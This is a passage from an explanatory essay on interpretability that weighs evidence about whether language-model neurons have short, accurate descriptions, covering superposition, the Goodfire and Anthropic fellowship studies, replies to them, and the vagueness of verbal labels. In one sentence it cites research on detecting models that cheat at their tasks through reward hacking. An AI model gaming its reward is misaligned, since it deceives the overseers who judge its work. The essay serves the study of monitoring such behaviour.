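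Such a neuron can still have a short description. "Lipstick or wild boars" is four words long and would be accurate if the neuron responded to nothing else. Describing a neuron briefly is harder when the list is long, or when its items have nothing in common, so that knowing the first five doesn't help anyone guess the sixth. A common feature may also be hard to spot. Clock faces and combination locks look unrelated until someone notices that both are round dials with marks around the edge, and even that wouldn't explain why a neuron that responds to both also responds to birds.

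### The superposition hypothesis

Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, whose outputs can be negative, and has to represent cats, cars and guitars. It can space the three directions evenly around a circle:

cat = (0.87, 0.5), car = (−0.87, 0.5), guitar = (0, −1)

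A later layer detects a cat by multiplying the two outputs by 0.87 and 0.5, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. It detects cars and guitars in the same way.

| Photo contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat check | Car check | Guitar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guitar | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
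| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The checks work perfectly when a photo contains only one of the three things. If it contains two, each registers at half strength, and if it contains all three, the signals cancel out. The arrangement therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

Neuron 2 responds equally to cats and cars, but not because they have anything in common. With all three directions rotated by 120 degrees, the checks would have worked just as well, but the neuron would have responded to a different pair. A description of neuron 2 could therefore only list the things it happens to respond to. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions that barely overlap, so the list for a single neuron could be very long.

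*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small artificial networks learn arrangements of this kind. If large networks do too, researchers should describe directions instead of neurons. Many turned to sparse autoencoders to find those directions. But an autoencoder's features come without names, so researchers have to describe them with the same methods and tests they use for neurons, and there are more features than neurons. Some features also have several meanings, as Sharma found in the aircraft classifier.

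### Mixed neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron is weak evidence of superposition, because polysemanticity can have other causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives several, including features whose directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. If the two-neuron layer represents only cats, as (0.71, 0.71), and cars, as (−0.71, 0.71), neuron 2 again responds to both. But the layer has as many neurons as features, and both checks still give 1 when a cat and a car appear together.

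A sparse autoencoder could also find these two directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore warns that interpretable features from an autoencoder don't prove superposition, which it says is still a hypothesis for large language models.

In language models, some of the apparent mixing comes from words with several meanings. A neuron that is active for both "river bank" and "financial bank" may look polysemantic only because it detects the word "bank" before the model distinguishes the two meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most neurons shared between two senses of a word were of this kind, and that only a small remainder showed superposition. Such a neuron has a short description, "the word 'bank'", but a researcher who expected each neuron to stand for a meaning would miss it.

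### The classic examples, reconsidered

Cammarata helped discover the classic examples of neurons that appear to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread these examples, and that ordinary generalisation explains most of the apparently unrelated responses.

One of the examples is a GoogLeNet circuit from *Zoom In*, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata believed that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read, much as the car check does in the toy example. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, so the circuit isn't an example of superposition. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

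The more important evidence comes from retraining GoogLeNet. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added newer design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks the original design overloaded the later layers, and that weak interpretability tools made them seem even harder to interpret.

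Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, rather than packing in more unrelated things as they should have if superposition were the cause. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds. According to a summary of the essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), layers that Cammarata shrank to very few neurons also seemed to stay interpretable, and sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

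This is a good argument that superposition didn't cause the messy neurons in GoogLeNet. It is less useful for describing the original network, whose later neurons are messy whatever the cause. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another old design, explanations based on principal components (the directions along which a layer's activations vary most) were both more complete and easier to understand than explanations based on neurons. This result doesn't refute Cammarata's account, which would predict messy neurons in a network that old.

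### Poles and offshoots

Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" seemed to have one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata started the 2023 OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to describe neurons, and says that only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by its most generous measure.

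A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many recent models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, called the gate g and the up value u, and combines them:

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values near zero. With g = 4, the activation is about 3.9 × 3 = 11.8 when u = 3, and about −11.8 when u = −3. With g = −4, the gate is nearly closed, so the activation is only about −0.2 even when u = 3. The neuron can therefore have a large positive or a large negative activation, and different text may cause each.

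Counting poles makes neurons look easier to describe than counting whole neurons does. A neuron whose positive pole detects recipes and whose negative pole detects court rulings has two unrelated jobs, but this method counts it as two clean poles. If both poles of every neuron mattered and were independent, 90% clean poles would mean that 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons had two clean poles, and each of those neurons would need two descriptions. That would still be a large improvement on 1.7%, although the two figures come from different models, tools and standards.

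Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture in what a neuron responds to to "recursive generalization", in which the neuron acquires new triggers during training that are related to its earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might call it polysemantic, but each step makes sense given the one before.

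A history of this kind explains why the triggers share a neuron, but it doesn't provide a short description. "Text containing 'iy'" misses "do it yourself", and "do-it-yourself projects" misses most words containing "iy". An accurate description would have to list the later triggers, which a reader could not have predicted from the neuron's original function. The triggers are more closely related than superposition would make them, but a one-line description would still have poor recall.

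It is also hard to say when two triggers are related. Cammarata describes a *Titanic* neuron that also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Most people would accept that these are connected, but annotators also found patterns in most random directions of BERT, so people are good at finding connections whether or not a network uses them. In a fair test, raters would judge real and scrambled sets of triggers without knowing which were which.

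Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on such choices, including how weak an activation can be and still count, and whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing. Counting weaker activations mostly adds related triggers. In small samples restricted to strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the percentage a rough indication.

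### Predicting neurons from their descriptions

A companion study in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provided more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a "mixture of experts" model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Cammarata is one of the study's five authors, all from Goodfire, an interpretability company.

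They first tested which activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If that is right, a description that covers only strong activations can still be useful. Earlier methods had also relied on strong activations, but mostly for convenience.

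To find out what neurons compute, they then traced which earlier neurons had caused each strong activation and which later neurons used it, and grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that was far more important than the rest. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. This is a better way to count a neuron's functions than judging whether its triggers look related, because the groups depend on how the network uses the neuron. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

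AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which another model used in several tests. In one test, that model predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and it was 95% accurate when the comparison passages were random text.

Random text makes this test easy for descriptions that are too broad. Suppose half of the passages activate the Colorado neuron and half are random, and the description is "American states". The judge correctly accepts every passage about Colorado and wrongly accepts only the random passages that mention a state. If 6% of the random passages do, the accuracy is 97%, better than the reported average, even though the description is wrong about 49 states. Including passages about Utah or Wyoming would reveal the mistake. The test is better at detecting descriptions that are too narrow, because the judge rejects some passages that activate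 the neuron. The 95% average therefore shows that the descriptions identify roughly the right subject, but not that they have the right scope.

The simulation test is harder. The researchers removed a neuron, which makes the model's predictions slightly worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description, token by token. This undid 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation would undo. With invented numbers, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation would undo 0.008 of that, the description undoes about 0.0058. The test resembles OpenAI's ablation score from 2023. An overly broad description would do worse here than in the passage test, because it would switch the neuron on at the wrong tokens and disturb the model's predictions.

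The agents' descriptions also allowed a model to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions based on coincidences in the exemplars could hardly have made this possible, but the result doesn't show that the descriptions are complete. For example, if a neuron responds to anything about Colorado, a model told only about the state's ski resorts might still write text that activates it more strongly than anything in the collection. Text written to maximise activation may also differ from ordinary text as much as a feature visualisation differs from a photo.

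None of these results alone shows that neurons are special, because agents might also write decent descriptions of random directions in Qwen. Tigges and colleagues' analysis of circuits includes random-direction baselines, which are the right kind of control. But the 95% and 73% figures cover only neurons. We could claim that neurons are the best units to describe only if random directions did clearly worse on the same two tests. Some older evidence suggests they would, since Network Dissection found far fewer concepts in random combinations of AlexNet's neurons than in the individual neurons.

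Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells interpretability software called Silico, which customers are more likely to buy if they believe that networks can be understood. Its research also promotes uses for such tools. For example, *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) is about detecting models that cheat at their tasks. This commercial interest is a reason to want replications by other groups, and some have begun.

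### Replies to the Goodfire studies

In the most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that the sparsity figures came from a single model. They ran a similar test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep active on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

| Model family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
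|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, someone trying to understand one token in that model would have up to 286,000 descriptions to consider.

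Goodfire's own figure is also less impressive when all the active neurons are counted. The model it tested has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched. With the expert's neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, or 12% if the rule ranks all the neurons together.

The router may also account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. If it sends an expert only tokens about geography, and researchers measure the expert's neurons only on those tokens, the neurons will seem very selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends less on the token itself, so the result may not apply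 there.

These results concern sparsity, but each neuron could still have a short description even if the network used many neurons at once. The title of inneratom-ai's post therefore claims more than their evidence so far supports. They have announced a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

A second reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), questions the choice of text. It argues that people want interpretability mainly for novel and unexpected behaviour, so a description should also work on unusual inputs, such as gibberish, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The BERT neurons whose patterns changed from one dataset to another are a reason to take this seriously, since a description that works on ordinary web text could fail in the cases an auditor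 cares about.

Some neurons in modern models also look messy. *DUNE* (2026), a method that splits neurons into more specific subunits, gives three examples from the smallest Gemma 3 model. One neuron responds to both web styling and conversational prose, another to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The method split them into 24, 19 and 24 subunits. Three chosen examples are little evidence of how common such neurons are, and this model may be an unusually hard case because it needed a larger share of its neurons on each token than the other Gemma models. But the third neuron's original description had scored 0.93 in an automated test, so a high score doesn't rule out that a neuron responds to a mixture of things.

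### What a neuron adds to the output

The third study, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, mostly set aside what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, asked what it contributes to the model's output. Transformers keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. When a neuron has activation a, it adds

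a × w

where w is a list of numbers that training has fixed. The neuron can add more or less of w, or subtract it, but it can't add anything else. Its effect is thus much simpler than the set of texts that activate it, which could in principle be anything.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has an effect on the output that can be described in one word, "John". It adds that word when a prompt asks about the author of the fourth Gospel, and also when a prompt asks about a password-cracking tool, because the tool is called John the Ripper. Someone who looked only at the two prompts would call the neuron polysemantic. The automated description from Choi and colleagues' system is based on what activates the neuron, and it doesn't mention John.

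The example also shows why poles matter. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it contributes "John" by adding −w. Anyone who looked up the meaning of w and ignored the minus sign would get the wrong answer.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is encouraging for output-side descriptions, because researchers could use one vocabulary for most of the model. But the 1% is a share of cases, so it doesn't measure how many neurons ever contribute two concepts.

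The result is also consistent with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The John neuron does this, and the study offers a reason. Its output-side description would not help a reader predict that a prompt about password cracking will activate it, unless they already knew the name of the tool. The word "John" also refers to two different Johns, so whether the neuron adds one concept or two depends on whether a concept is a word or a meaning, the same difficulty as with "bank".

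In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tested whether neurons were useful in practice, choosing them using exemplars, automated descriptions and readings of their output vectors. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Descriptions good enough to pick out useful neurons must contain a fair amount of truth, even if many would fail a strict test of precision and recall.

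In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of feed-forward (MLP) layers, the kind all three studies examined. The argument is that the residual stream has a greater need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference between features. If this is right, many neurons may have short descriptions, but describing the residual stream, as most verbalizers try to do, would still require some way to separate overlapping features.

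Together, the three studies make it likely that weak tools and a focus on inputs caused many of the earlier failures. They give much weaker evidence about how short an accurate description can be. A neuron can have one main function and still need a list of offshoots, a second description for its other pole and a third for its effect on the output.

### The vagueness of ordinary language

Even a correct description can be unclear. Huang and colleagues give the example "years between 2000 and 2003". English speakers disagree about whether this includes 2000 and 2003, and the answer varies with the context. Suppose a neuron is active on 2000, 2001 and 2002. If we read the description as including both end points, its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 1. If we read it as including neither, its precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3.

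Huang and colleagues chose the inclusive reading for their example, and remarked that explanations "often need their own explanations". They also had to decide what counts as a mention of a year, since "the year before 2002" refers to 2001 without containing "2001". They left ambiguous sentences out of their audit, which was fair to GPT-4, but people using the descriptions will encounter such cases too.

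Some descriptions can be made precise. For descriptions of spelling, the researchers used a short program to decide which strings fitted, which left no borderline cases. Nobody can write such a program for "small or minor changes", and a definition that settled every case would no longer be short. Verbal descriptions also convey little about how strongly a neuron activates. A reader given the description "the *Titanic*" wouldn't learn that other voyages activate the neuron weakly, and adding the voyages without the word "weakly" would make them sound as important as the *Titanic*.

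Vagueness doesn't matter for many purposes. An engineer searching for neurons related to ships will find the *Titanic* neuron with either description. Vagueness is a bigger problem for someone who has to predict whether a neuron will stay inactive in a particular case, for instance before using it to block dangerous requests.

### From labels to a computation

Suppose that every neuron had a short, precise and true description. A list of these descriptions would still not explain what a group of neurons does. Take two neurons labelled "dog" and "grass", which output 1 when the thing is present and 0 otherwise, and two ways in which a third neuron could combine them:

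ReLU(dog + grass − 1)

ReLU(dog − grass)

The first is active only when a dog and grass appear together, and the second only when there is a dog but no grass. Both have the same list of labels, "dog, grass", because the labels leave out the weights that connect the neurons, which is where the two differ.

Systems that summarise labels can hide this gap. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) describes how Transluce's system handles the many neurons active on a text. A language model shortens each neuron's description, a program groups descriptions with similar meanings, and each group gets a title. The system tests the descriptions by using them to predict activations, but it never tests the titles against any neuron. The neurons in a group called "moral judgement" therefore have similar descriptions but may not work together.

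Huang and colleagues have some evidence that similar descriptions are a poor guide to what a group of neurons represents. They chose the neurons whose descriptions were closest in meaning to a given concept, trained a linear classifier to detect the concept from those neurons' activations, and compared it with a classifier that used random neurons from the same layer.

| Neurons in the group | F1, chosen by description | F1, random |
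|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A single neuron chosen by its description was far better than a random one, but 16 neurons chosen this way were only slightly better than 16 random ones. Information about the concept seems to have been spread so widely through the layer that nearly any 16 neurons contained much of it.

The alternative is to find groups of neurons by what they do and name them afterwards. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses two experiments to look for such groups, which it calls "communities". A community is necessary if removing it substantially changes the model's prediction of the next token. It is sufficient if the prediction stays much the same when the other MLP neurons in those layers are removed instead. In one case, six neurons, plus four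 that are always active, were enough to largely preserve a prediction. The median KL divergence between the original and new probabilities was 0.053, where 0 means they are identical.

These experiments show that a group matters for a prediction, but not how it works. To learn that, researchers have to trace the connections. The same paper cites researchers who did this and identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out addition in base 10. Labels could list the numbers each neuron responds to, but to understand how the model gets from 36 + 59 to 95, a reader would also need to know how later neurons combine these neurons' outputs.
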